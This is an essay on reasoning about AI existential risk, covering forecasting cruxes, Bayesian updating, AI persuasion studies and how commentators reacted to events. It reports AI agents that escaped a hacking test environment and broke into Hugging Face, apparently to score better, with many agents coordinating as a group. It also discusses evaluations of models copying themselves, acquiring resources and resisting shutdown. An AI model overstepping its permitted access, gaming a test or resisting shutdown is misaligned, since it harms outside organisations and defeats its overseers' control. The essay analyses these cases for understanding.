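A question can be informative to two people without bringing them closer. For this, Rosenberg and colleagues used value of discrimination, which compares two people's disagreement now with the disagreement they should expect once they know the answer. They measured disagreement by adding what each person would gain in log score by adopting the other's credence if the other were right. For credences *a* and *b*, the sum simplifies to

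disagreement = (*a* − *b*) × log(odds of *a* / odds of *b*)

and then

value of discrimination = disagreement now − expected disagreement after the answer

The two people usually differ about how likely the crux is, so the calculation uses the geometric mean of their odds. If the result is positive, they should expect to disagree less once they learn the answer, and the question is a convergent crux. If it is negative, the question is a divergent crux.

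Ideally, one convergent crux would account for the whole disagreement. Suppose Cora and Dan both thought that a certain event would mean a 50% chance of catastrophe, and that there would be no danger without it. Dan would have to give the event a 50% chance and Cora 0.2%. Once they knew whether it had happened, they would agree on the risk.

The strongest divergent crux to resolve by 2030 was whether the alignment researchers would halve their estimates. In the middle pair for this question, the concerned participant's forecast was 30%, and it would fall to 15% if the researchers did so and rise to 33.8% if they didn't. The skeptic, whose forecast of one in a billion was a typo for one in a million, wouldn't move either way. Both thought the researchers would probably not change their minds, so the most likely result was a wider gap between the two participants.

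Conservation of expected evidence also explains why good convergent cruxes are rare. If two people agree on how likely an event is, each person's average future credence equals their present credence, so the average gap between them in percentage points can't shrink unless the person with the lower credence might end up with the higher one. Otherwise, they can expect to get closer only if they disagree about how likely the event is. The Forecasting Research Institute makes a related point about a question that would settle a large disagreement: "If such a question existed, they would already disagree less." That's plausible as a tendency, but the imaginary Cora and Dan are an exception. They have such a question because they disagree so strongly about whether the event will happen.

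### The best shared question, and where it stands

The study's best question for narrowing disagreement was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. It was the best question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant, and no other question was best for more than seven. Yet it would remove only about 5% of the disagreement for the median pair.

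The worried person in that pair gave the finding a 31.5% chance. Their credence would rise from 22.9% to 30.5% if it appeared and fall to 19.4% if it didn't. The skeptic gave it a 15% chance and would end up at about 0.2% either way. So the two can move closer only if the worried person becomes less worried. By the worried person's own forecasts, their credence should stay the same on average, and so should the gap in percentage points. By the skeptic's forecasts, the worried person's credence should fall by about 1.8 points on average.

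(The 5% refers to the logarithmic measure. Rosenberg and colleagues applied it to the 22.7-point gap to get their figure of about 21.5 points. Averaging the percentage-point gaps directly gives about 21.7.)

The researchers also calculated how much the skeptics would learn if the concerned group were right about how likely each event was. The METR question ranked eighth in value of information using the skeptics' own forecasts, but second using the concerned group's, with a value about 120 times higher. A difference like that is an opportunity for a bet, because the concerned group thinks the skeptics will be more surprised than the skeptics themselves expect.

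A positive answer requires an evaluator to conclude that models have all three abilities, either in the real world or in tests that closely simulate it. Models wouldn't have to copy themselves, but they would have to be able to make detailed, workable plans for doing so without direct human help. Avoiding shutdown means successfully resisting shutdown attempts outside a controlled environment. One skeptic objected that models might only barely meet these conditions, that having an ability doesn't mean using it to hurt anyone, and that a positive finding would probably lead people to strengthen safeguards.

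As of October 2026, the question is unresolved and has more than four years to run, but it looks less far-fetched than it did in 2023. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during evaluations. These break-ins have some bearing on whether AI systems can acquire resources, but they don't show that a system could plan how to copy itself or withstand a determined effort to shut it down.

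People can update before the formal answer arrives. The median skeptic in 2023 gave the finding a 1% chance and said it would raise their credence in catastrophe to 1%. If that skeptic now gives the finding a 20% chance and the rest of their view is unchanged, their credence should nearly triple, from about 0.1% to about 0.3%. That would still be far below the credence of anyone in the concerned group.

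### Other reasons, and things that only feel like reasons

When people change their minds, most do so after hearing that an argument is flawed, somebody's prediction failed, or an expert has spoken up, rather than by waiting for a forecasting question to resolve.

A flaw in an argument is a good reason to change your estimate, but only as far as what it would have been without the argument. Suppose Dan's estimate would be 10% if he had never heard that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid shutdown. If someone shows him that the argument is worthless, he should drop to 10%, not to zero, because a bad argument for a claim isn't evidence that the claim is false. Likewise, if Cora learns that the safety record of past technologies is a poor guide to AI, she has less reason to be confident but no new reason to be alarmed. How far she should move depends on what else supports her estimate.

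A failed prediction counts more against a theory the more firmly the theory made it and the more firmly a rival theory predicted the opposite. If an event was 90% likely under one theory and 30% likely under the other, its failure to happen favours the second by 7 to 1. If the forecasts were 55% and 45%, the failure favours the second by only about 1.2 to 1, however publicly the first forecast was made. It also matters whether the theory implied the prediction. For example, if a blogger who is worried about AI gets the date of a product launch wrong, that doesn't test the claim that AI systems acquire unintended goals.

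Expert testimony is most useful when it is hard to predict. When a long-standing critic of AI repeats the criticism, we learn almost nothing, because everyone expected it. We can learn a lot when an expert changes their mind, but how much depends on the reason. One skeptic in the study said that alignment researchers' current arguments didn't convince him, so he wasn't sure he should follow them if they became less worried. He said it would depend on why they did. That seems right, because if a new experiment changes an expert's mind, other people can check the experiment.

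When experts hear an argument and don't change their minds, that is some evidence against the argument, but less if they were chosen because they had already rejected it. A reader commenting under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that if a complicated argument fails to move a group of smart people with good forecasting records, this is an "extremely strong signal" that the argument isn't good enough. But the organisers had deliberately recruited people who had already heard much of the case and rejected it. Suppose such people would hold firm 95% of the time if the argument were bad and 60% of the time if it were good. Their holding firm would then count against the argument by only about 1.6 to 1.

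Tone is much weaker evidence, because people can be smug, frightened or calm whether they are right or wrong about AI. An opponent's motives, like those of a salesman or campaigner, matter mainly for deciding how much to trust their unsupported claims.

A weak argument for your own view can be evidence against it, depending on who makes it. Any popular view attracts bad arguments, whether it is true or false, so hearing one from a stranger online shouldn't change your confidence. But if you ask the best-informed defender of your view for their strongest argument and it is poor, a better one probably doesn't exist, since this person would probably have known it and used it. That should make you a little less confident, though many people instead feel relieved that the other side's arguments are worse.

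### Why feeling persuaded is weak evidence

Being convinced by an argument is evidence for its conclusion only to the extent that true conclusions convince you more often than false ones. Suppose a friend convinces you 40% of the time when they are right and 10% of the time when they are wrong. If this friend convinces you, your odds that they are right should go up by a factor of 4. A brilliant advocate might convince you 80% of the time when right and 60% of the time when wrong. The advocate is far more likely to convince you, but when they do, your odds should go up by a factor of only about 1.3.

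AI systems have become advocates of this kind. Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. They compared AI systems with human persuaders, including members of the public, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could earn £1,000 bonuses.

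Hackenburg and colleagues trace the AI's advantage to how much information it can quickly put into a conversation. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI limited to human speed and message length. This should make people more careful, because an AI can write twenty claims faster than anyone can check them.

Checking the facts wouldn't be enough anyway, since a persuader can mislead people using only true ones. Suppose researchers have run 100 safety tests on AI models. Each test had a 30% chance of an alarming result if the risk is real and a 15% chance if it isn't. If you picked five tests at random and all five were alarming, the odds that the risk is real would go up by a factor of 32. But if a campaigner picked five alarming tests to show you, you would learn almost nothing, because there would almost certainly be at least five to choose from whether or not the risk is real.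 You would need to know how many of the 100 tests were alarming.

Persuasive AI systems can still be worth listening to. In Costello and colleagues' experiments with conspiracy believers, evidence accounted for most of the persuasion, and the believers mostly became less confident in theories that deserved doubt. But information persuades people of false things as well as true ones, so they need a way to tell which is happening. One check is to ask whether the same persuader could have moved you just as far in the other direction. You can test this by having an AI system argue each side as strongly as it can, ideally twice, on different days and in a different order. Your agreement is weak evidence if you side with whichever case you heard last, and better evidence if one case still looks stronger after you've heard the reply to it.

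The same reasoning applies when an argument fails to persuade you. If a nervous speaker explains AI risk badly and Cora isn't convinced, she has learned something about the speaker. She should read the best version of the case she can find before she counts her reaction as evidence against the risk.

### Acting without agreeing

People can have a reason to act on AI risk without raising their estimate of it. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the best arguments for concern, the skeptics were much more likely than the concerned group to mention caution about extreme outcomes, even unlikely ones. The skeptic whose forecast was one in a million wrote that people should "prepare/scenario plan for the absolute worst". Others, who put the risk at around 1% or less, said that 1% was already too high.

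Whether you should support a policy usually depends on whether your credence is above some threshold, so evidence can change your credence a lot without changing what you should do. Cora puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and Dan puts it at 25%, but both support a safety rule that is worth adopting at any risk above 0.02%, so they don't need to settle their disagreement to decide on that rule. If the threshold were 2%, Cora would need evidence about 20 times more likely if the risk is real than if it isn't to support the rule, and Dan would need evidence about 16 times more likely if the risk isn't real to oppose it.

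People who disagree about the risk won't always agree on policy. The skeptic at one in a million falls below even the lower threshold. Some policies also have serious drawbacks. A long pause in AI development might delay medical treatments, and people whose risk estimates differ a hundredfold will probably disagree about whether that is acceptable. Cora and Dan could easily agree on independent testing but disagree on a pause.

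Testing is a particularly good candidate for agreement because the results would inform both sides. People who expect different results can still agree that the tests are worth paying for. Those who are concerned would find out whether their fears were coming true while there was still time to respond, and skeptics would get the real-world evidence they say theoretical arguments lack.

Keeping belief and action separate also makes it easier to estimate the risk honestly. Someone who opposes a pause may be tempted to lower their estimate, and someone who wants more money for safety research may be tempted to raise theirs. Neither needs to change their estimate to defend their position. Cora can say that the risk is 0.1% and still worth spending money on, and Dan can say that it is 25% and that a particular law would do nothing to reduce it.

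## Who has changed their mind about AI risk, and what moved them?

In March 2026, people at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* estimated the risk from AI before and after hearing Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI could have, because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

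About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power if nobody outside the AI companies did much to restrain them. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%. The median overstates the shift, since the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9% and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 went up and six went down.

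People who had heard less about the subject moved more.

| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One more person had heard nothing at all.) This is roughly how people should update under Bayes' rule, since the arguments were newer to some than to others. The experts had not started with higher estimates than everyone else, so a higher starting point doesn't explain why none of them went up. But there were only ten experts, and the 20% who moved down were two people. Kestin and Soares also had people rate their own familiarity, and only after the event, so someone who found the talk unconvincing may have been more likely to say that they had heard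 it all before.

The Harvard audience was unusually concerned about AI risk. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median answer of 5% to a similar question that didn't include the assumption about unrestrained companies. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

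The study had no control group, such as people who heard a skeptic speak for an hour, and no follow-up to see whether the change lasted. Some people may have raised their estimates because they felt they were expected to, although the survey was anonymous. One of the study's two authors gave the talk.

Kestin and Soares report that the data are 3,734 times more likely if people who changed their answers tended to raise them than if they were equally likely to raise or lower them. This is good evidence that the event changed people's answers, but it has no bearing on whether they had good reason to change them. People also became more confident in their answers, newcomers most of all. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people really changed their views, but greater confidence is weak evidence of being right.

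### From talking to acting

The best-known people to become publicly worried about AI are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make today's systems possible. In May 2023 both signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which Kestin and Soares later used for their question about global priorities. Their signatures show what they believed by then, but not what had changed their minds.

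Noah Smith, an economist who writes the blog Noahpinion, has explained his change in much more detail. In early 2023 he argued that language models wouldn't destroy humanity because all they could do was talk. They would have to persuade people to destroy themselves or teach them how. In his February 2026 post *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, he said he had overlooked that computer code is also a language. Models could learn to write it, and then to act through it with little human help. He now worries, for example, that AI will soon write the software that runs farm machinery and could cause mass starvation by shutting that machinery down.

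In Liron Shapira's interview *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, Smith put the chance of either extinction or the collapse of civilisation at about 10%. He had previously put extinction at 0.1%, and thought he would have put collapse at around 1%. His estimate for a godlike superintelligence killing everyone had barely changed. He had become worried about an earlier stage, when AI might be able to carry out an order to create and release a deadly virus but would have no stable aims of its own.

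New evidence was a large part of why Smith changed his mind. His old argument depended on AI being unable to act, and by 2026 it could. He also credits the economist Chad Jones, who told him that AI's worst effects would probably arrive before its best ones, and forecasts that convinced him he had been thinking about an unlikely kind of disaster.

The 10% figure has a weaker basis. Smith asked several AI models for their estimates, which he says began at about 1.5%. He then "badgered" them with reasons for pessimism until they reached 10%, and couldn't get them much higher. This measures how far the models give way when pushed in one direction. If he had pushed equally hard in the other, they might have ended up below 1.5%. Smith also saw a study in which forecasts clustered around zero and 10%, and decided that people should act as if the second cluster were right. The second cluster is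 a reason for caution, but it doesn't make 10% correct.

When readers asked why another of his recent posts sounded so gloomy, Smith answered that his rabbit had been ill and he was in a bad mood. He blames the mood for the post's tone, but says he really had become more worried about catastrophe.

### A worrier who began to doubt

Richard Hanania, a political writer, instead became more doubtful about AI risk in early 2023. Around 2017 he had read the philosopher Nick Bostrom on AI and spent a few weeks in dread, then went back to his life, suspecting that humanity didn't have much of a future. He explained in his essay *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?* that reading skeptics had given him doubts. Marginal Revolution quoted the essay in *Richard Hanania on AGI risk* (February 2023).

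His main argument is that extra intelligence often makes little difference, because some problems are too easy to need it and others are so hard that it hardly helps. He suggests that no amount of intelligence would get Xi Jinping to resign and play American football in Kansas City. Taking over the world may also be too hard. A chess program can practise against itself because its simulation is the actual game, but a simulation of human society would leave out too much to be reliable.

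This is a reasonable objection to stories in which an AI manipulates one government after another, but it works less well against simpler ways an AI could cause disaster. One reader replied that an AI could engineer a disease, which requires much less understanding of politics. Three years later, Smith came to worry about the same kind of danger.

Hanania then moved further after discussing the subject with the psychologist Steven Pinker and with Robin Hanson, the economist who argued that people should check where their priors came from. He wrote that these conversations had "shifted my views quite a bit". He already knew both men and considered them two of the smartest critics of the case for doom. They may well have taught him something, but if he had known two equally clever people on the other side instead, he would have heard different arguments.

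Hanania's later essay *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction* lists eight ways in which the worriers could be wrong and gives each a probability, which he says he made up. They range from 10% for AI simply turning out to be benevolent to 35% for AI research stagnating indefinitely. If the eight are independent, there is a 12% chance that none of them is true and the worriers are right. Hanania then lowers this to 4% by excluding catastrophes that nobody could prevent or that politics would stop people from preventing. The 4% figure helps in deciding whether to work on the problem, but the excluded catastrophes would be just as deadly.

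The eight reasons aren't independent, as Hanania partly admits. He suggests that one of his two reasons for thinking AI would be easy to align is part of the other, and that two others, about the nature and limits of intelligence, are close to the same idea. Counting only the more probable reason from each pair would raise the 12% to about 22%, though he thinks arguments he hasn't listed would lower it again.

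Hanania became more doubtful about AI risk and calculated it at 12%, while Smith became more worried and settled on 10%. Neither number is precise, and Smith's also covers the collapse of civilisation. Still, they ended up with similar estimates, so it would be odd to classify them only by the direction in which they moved.

It isn't even clear how far Hanania moved, because his two essays give different accounts of his change of mind. In the first, he says Bostrom's arguments seemed plausible, and the number of smart people who agreed with them made him more confident they were right. In the later one, he says he had always felt instinctively that the worriers were wrong, but adds that this could be motivated reasoning, because he didn't want to give up his other interests to work on AI. Perhaps he found the arguments convincing but never quite believed them.

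### The same break-in, read differently

People's updates are easier to compare when they respond to the same event. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to do better on the test. OpenAI had deliberately switched off safety guardrails for the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

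*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a change of mind in someone who already worked for an organisation focused on AI safety. The writer had put the chance of doom at 5–15%, based mostly on feeling, and had laughed at the idea that an AI might decide to escape from a lab during an evaluation. After the break-in, the writer came to see a serious loss of control as the default unless society responds. According to the post, the vividness of the incident removed a belief that had served as an emotional buffer.

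Vividness is a poor reason to change your mind, but something the writer had considered absurd had also happened, which is a better reason. It still fell short of the escape they had laughed at. *On the Loose* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), explains that the agents reached the internet but never copied themselves out of OpenAI's systems.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the rival company Anthropic, was already worried before July. In *Import AI 471*, Clark (2026) says his worry about humans losing a conflict with machines "just went up a lot" after investigators published details of the incident. He was alarmed that hundreds of agents had set up a way to communicate and then acted as a group, some of them to their own detriment. He thinks people are much worse at this. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk and found the incident far more severe than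 she had expected.

Scott Alexander, who is also worried about AI, hardly changed his mind. In *The Hugging Face Incident*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he called the incident a textbook example of an AI pursuing success in ways its makers didn't intend, and said nothing about it was conceptually surprising. In *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, he wrote that he found it hard to understand people who had changed their views because of it. They included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said it was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally".

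All of these people could be responding reasonably if they had expected different things. The figures below are invented.

| Reader's view before the break-in | Chance of such an incident if the risk is real | Chance if it isn't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents will obviously do this soon | 95% | 90% | about 1.1 |
| Only a dangerous kind of AI would do this | 20% | 2% | 10 |
| It would take a very careless test | 10% | 10% | 1 |

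The first reader isn't surprised and barely changes their estimate of the risk. The third is very surprised, but only by OpenAI's carelessness, so they have no reason to change theirs. How shocked people are is therefore a poor guide to how much they should change their estimates.

### The case for calm

Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, holds a view close to the third reader's. On Yascha Mounk's podcast in September 2026, he blamed the break-in on a badly designed test. He thinks OpenAI was sensible to remove the controls, just as a carmaker might cut a brake line to see what happens. But the test environment then failed completely, and he suspects incompetence and negligence. He also thinks talk of a thousand agents is misleading, because they were one program running many times in parallel, and he objects to describing such programs as having intentions. He considers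 extinction about as worrying as an alien landing, though he thinks AI can do a lot of damage and needs reasonable controls.

Alexander lists much the same mitigating factors as Kaplan, including the missing guardrails, the possibly botched test environment, and the fact that a hacking test naturally suggests hacking. They mainly disagree about what these facts mean. Kaplan thinks a program that does harm without intending to is an unsafe product, like a toy that a child can choke on. Alexander points out that an AI that turned the world into paperclips would also be following someone's instructions.

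Alexander is right that the case for worry has never depended on malice. Kaplan is right that the failure of the test environment is evidence about OpenAI's competence, and a better test might have prevented the break-in. But that failure doesn't explain why the agents used the opportunity as they did. His point about the thousand agents is less reassuring than it sounds, because copies of one program share its flaws and could all go wrong together.

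Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, similarly calls the incident a systems problem more than an alignment problem, and would prefer accounts that read like a crash report. Describing the incident that way would be a good test of Clark's alarm, some of which comes from words like "selflessness". In drier language, the agents often helped one another even when it did nothing for their own tasks. That description is less frightening, but the behavior would still matter to anyone relying on the agents to work separately.

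Some people dismissed the incident more quickly. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, describes readers who called it a marketing stunt or said the AI was only imitating science fiction. Altman said OpenAI had paused training afterwards, and Alexander doubts that a company would invent an incident that made it pause training. Imitating science fiction might explain the agents' behaviour, but it is no reason to expect better behaviour next time, because the same stories will still exist.

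Alexander also thought the economist Tyler Cowen was reassured by how little harm the attack had done, and replied that the first cloud of a hurricane may bring only light rain. Both worried and unworried people would probably expect a mild first incident, so it shouldn't change either group's views much.

People worried about AI risk can overstate their case too. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, objected when people he knew said the break-in proved that current alignment methods don't work. He suspected that OpenAI hadn't used those methods on some of the models involved. Alexander thought this was only a guess, but people rarely question evidence that seems to support their own side, as Shlegeris did.

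The reactions also don't divide neatly between people who are impressed by AI and people who aren't. Gary Marcus has spent years criticising exaggerated claims about language models, but in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* he says the break-in should be a wake-up call and wants the industry to slow down or pause. Kaplan, who has suggested that AI may already have reached something like general intelligence, wants much less drastic measures.

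### Can a bad incident lower the risk?

Before July, Smith had argued in his interview with Shapira that incidents of rogue AI lower the chance of doom, because they could frighten people into taking precautions while the damage is still small. In a later Noahpinion post, he mentions Jacob Bruggeman, who compared the break-in to the Morris Worm of 1988, a scary but non-destructive attack that led people to secure their networks.

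If incidents make Smith less worried, then by conservation of expected evidence, a year without any should make him more worried. That is coherent for someone who already expects dangerous AI and wonders only whether people will get a warning, but it is harder to justify for someone who doubted that AI could get out of control. The break-in should first make that person more worried, because it is evidence that AI could get out of control.

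Smith didn't announce a lower estimate after the break-in. He wrote that time would tell whether it was a step towards takeover or a healthy warning. He drew other lessons, including that AI will take longer to replace workers than most people think, because someone will have to supervise agents like these.

Soon after the incident became public, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing AI development. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said the letter made him more hopeful about the plans he considers good. Alexander calculated that this raised Kokotajlo's estimate of humanity's chance of survival by fewer than ten percentage points. The break-in may not have caused the letter, but Kokotajlo, who had been very worried, became less worried within weeks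 of the break-in. The Effective Altruism Forum writer also hoped that the warning would work, but feared that new laws would come too late.

### The people who don't write essays

Public accounts of changed minds can't show how often people change their minds, because few people would write a post about keeping the same view. In the Harvard survey, 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer before and after. A large change, however, can attract attention. Shapira said he invited Smith back because prominent thinkers so rarely change their minds about AI doom by so much.

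It can't show which direction is more common, either. Suppose 100 people became more worried after the break-in and 100 became less worried, but the first group were five times as likely to write about it. A reader would see five alarmed essays for every calm one, although opinion as a whole hadn't shifted. The difference could easily be that large, because someone who has become frightened has a reason to warn others, while someone who has stopped worrying may just move on. Rosenberg and colleagues could see that their concerned group had become less worried only because they asked everyone in it.

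Even the published cases can be hard to interpret. In July the journalist Mathew Ingram headlined a post *Should we be worried about the Hugging Face hack?*, and in September he followed it with *Yes, we should be very worried about the Hugging Face hack*. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been worried all along and chosen a more cautious headline the first time.

The reasons people give are also less reliable than they seem. Smith noticed his bad mood and Hanania suspected himself of motivated reasoning, but other people may have been influenced by things they never noticed. Experiments like those Costello and colleagues ran with conspiracy believers are a much better way to find out what moves people. For the break-in, the best evidence would come from a group who gave their estimates in June 2026 and again in September, including everyone who had no change to announce.

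## When is someone worth engaging on whether a long-term risk is real?

Conversations with Pinker and Hanson changed Hanania's mind about AI risk, but eight weeks of organised argument barely moved the median skeptic in Rosenberg and colleagues' study. Arguing takes time, so people who care about a risk need to choose whom to argue with, and the right choice depends on what they hope to achieve.

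Whether Dan should argue with Cora depends on what he wants to achieve. If he wants to change her mind, she has to be capable of changing it. If he wants to inform people who are listening, she can be immovable, as long as the listeners aren't and she argues honestly enough for them to learn something. If he wants to find out whether he is wrong, she has to know things he doesn't or notice flaws he has missed. An expert who won't change her mind can still be an excellent critic, so Dan could miss useful criticism by dismissing one for stubbornness alone.

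Here are five things he could look for in her, and roughly how much each matters for each purpose.

| What to look for | To change her mind | To inform an audience | To test his own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| She can name something that would move her | Useful | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |
| She can state his view in terms he accepts | Unnecessary | Useful | Very useful |
| She accepts that some evidence bears on the question | Nearly essential | Useful | Useful |
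| She has admitted a mistake before | Slightly useful | Unnecessary | Slightly useful |
| She disputes a particular step that they can discuss | Useful | Useful | Nearly essential |

### How good are these signs?

Asking people what would change their minds is a popular test, but the answer is easy to misread. Some concerned participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' study lowered their forecasts because of policy attention they hadn't expected to matter much, so a person who can't think of anything on the spot may still change their mind when something happens. Another person can pass the test with a useless answer, such as "I'd worry if an AI had already killed a billion people." A better question is what could happen in the next three years that would change their estimate of the risk, and by how much. A skeptic who would go from 0.1% to 1% has described a tenfold increase, even if the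 answer may sound stubborn.

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed an "ideological Turing test", which you pass if you can describe an opposing view so well that people can't tell you don't hold it. In a looser version, your opponent only has to accept your summary. According to the chapter headings of *Are AI Doomers “Calling for Violence” Against AI CEOs*, Shapira passed such a test in a debate with the investor Steven Balik over whether Yudkowsky had incited violence. About 15 minutes later they found common ground, and a minute after that they discussed why Balik calls Yudkowsky an "esoterrorist".

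Rosenberg and colleagues' two groups could mostly describe each other's views and still ended up far apart, so mutual understanding isn't enough for agreement. It isn't necessary for persuasion either. At the Harvard event, newcomers shifted their views more than people who knew the subject well, and a newcomer can't be expected to summarise a case they have never heard. If Dan refused to talk to anyone who couldn't state his view, he would exclude the people he was most likely to persuade. When he wants criticism, he should care more about whether someone can state his view, because an opponent who misunderstands him will find flaws in a view he doesn't hold.

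If Cora thought no evidence could bear on AI risk, Dan would have no evidence to offer her. Few people hold this position, though some seem to at first. Prospect, for example, objected to the framing of the debate rather than the probabilities, and argued that the AI industry had exploited a long history of stories about intelligent machines. That is a claim about why people are worried, and Dan could look for evidence on it, for instance by checking whether researchers with no ties to the industry and little interest in science fiction reach the same conclusions.

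Whether someone has admitted past errors is weaker evidence of openness than it looks. Someone who has made few mistakes has few to admit, and a person can admit a trivial one to seem reasonable. An admission is more informative if the mistake came from reasoning the person still uses. People also admit fewer mistakes when their opponents treat every admission as proof that the person can't be trusted.

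Someone is most worth engaging when they dispute a particular step in the argument. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) quotes Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the research organisation RAND. He calls extinction forecasts "prophecies" because, he says, they all rely on untestable assumptions about how events would lead to extinction. That objection is hard to discuss in general terms, but he and his colleagues also examined three routes to extinction: nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. They couldn't rule extinction out, but they concluded that all three routes would require human action and that anyone attempting them would face serious practical constraints. A worried person can respond by asking which steps in making and spreading a pathogen need people, and whether an AI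 could hire or deceive them.

### "Literally zero"

Prakash Narayanan, who comments on AI news for nearly 60,000 followers on X, clearly fails the most popular of these tests. In a debate with Shapira in autumn 2026, he first put the chance of doom by 2050 at 0%, or "maybe 5% on the high end", then settled on "literally zero".

Narayanan expects AI to begin improving itself within a year, and thinks it may already be smarter than any individual person. Shapira asked whether he could imagine an incident, far more shocking than the Hugging Face break-in, that would make him take doom seriously. Narayanan answered that he already expected much crazier things to happen. He said all biological creatures might die, but he completely ruled out the death of all humans.

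No evidence can move a credence of exactly zero, so if Narayanan means it, Dan can't persuade him. But his first answer went up to 5%, which suggests that "zero" may mean that he isn't worried. He also gives a 5% chance that every human body will have been discarded for silicon by 2050. He presumably thinks people would live on as software and doesn't count that as doom. If it does count, his estimate is 50 times the median skeptic's in Rosenberg and colleagues' study. It would be sensible to find out what he counts as doom before arguing about how certain he is.

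His reasons are also open to discussion. He thinks competition will keep any one AI from dominating the future, that somebody has to pay for every data centre, and that even self-improving AI would have to wait for people to build them. These are good reasons to doubt that an AI could take over the world in a few weeks, but they are much less reassuring about an AI that helps someone release a deadly virus, which might need no new data centres. He also claimed that most of humanity and all economists agree with him. But most people have probably never considered the question carefully, and the economist Noah Smith gave Shapira an estimate of 0.1%, not zero, even before Smith became more worried.

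So the debate could still be useful to the audience, and to Shapira if he hadn't thought enough about who would pay for the data centres.

Unlike Narayanan, Jerry Kaplan, the Stanford teacher who blamed the break-in on a badly designed test, meets this standard. He told Mounk that he couldn't say categorically that AI won't wipe out humanity. That is easy to say, but he also considers biological warfare a real existential risk. A worried person would do better to start by asking him how much AI might help someone wage it than by asking him for a probability.

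### Asking the same of yourself

Dan should also apply these tests to himself. He should know what would move him from 25% to below 5%, and when he last admitted a mistake about AI that mattered to his case. People tend to judge themselves generously, so Cora should do the judging where possible. She can say whether his summary of her view is fair, and he can write down what would change his mind and give her a dated copy.

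If Dan finds that nothing would change his mind, he can still try to inform an audience. But he shouldn't invite Cora to search for the truth with him, because she would be the only one searching.

### Can you tell in advance who will change their mind?

*Winning Arguments*, a 2016 paper by Chenhao Tan and colleagues, studied ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that change their view, even partly. The researchers used this large record to compare successful replies with similar ones that had failed to persuade the same person.

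Successful replies tended to use different words from the original post, which suggests that they contained new points. They also tended to be longer and calmer. Hedged language was also more common in successful replies, although people often advise speakers to sound certain. Early replies did better than later ones.

Discussions that went a few rounds succeeded more often than single replies, but long exchanges rarely ended in a delta. Someone who is persuaded in the second round has no reason to continue to the eighth, so the people still arguing by then are mostly the hard cases. The pattern therefore doesn't prove that arguing for longer makes people stubborn, but it is still a reason to hesitate before writing an eighth reply.

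The researchers also tried to predict from the original post alone whether its writer would change their mind. Their models did only slightly better than guessing. People who wrote "I" were somewhat more likely to change their minds than people who wrote "we", perhaps because it is harder to give up an opinion that belongs to a group.

Everyone who posted on the forum had agreed to consider changing their mind, so closed-minded people had mostly excluded themselves, which may have made the remaining differences harder to detect. Even so, that difficulty is a reason not to trust a quick impression of whether somebody is open. Dan would do better to offer Cora one good argument she hasn't heard and see how she responds over a few exchanges.

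### Double crux

If Cora responds well, they need a way to find out what they actually disagree about. Duncan Sabien described one called double crux, which the Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation in California, taught at its workshops. A double crux is a belief that two people disagree about and that is a crux for both of them, so settling it should change one person's mind about the main question. The method goes roughly like this:

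1. Choose a disagreement and make it specific. Cora and Dan might ask whether the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 is above 1%.
2. Separately, each person lists the beliefs that their answer depends on.
3. They compare lists and look for a belief on which both answers depend. Perhaps Cora thinks people would notice a dangerous AI system and shut it down in time, and Dan thinks they wouldn't.
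4. Each imagines finding out that the other is right about this belief, and checks that they really would change their answer.
5. They investigate that belief together. If they can't settle it directly, they repeat the process on the belief itself.

The method gives two people a shared question to investigate, so neither has to defend a whole worldview at once. The check in the fourth step is valuable because people often name a reason that sounds important and then discover they would keep their view without it.

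Gregory Lewis objected in *Contra Double Crux* (2017) that people's considered views on difficult subjects usually rest on many considerations and seldom on a single decisive belief, or crux. Double cruxes should be rarer still, because the same belief has to be decisive for two people.

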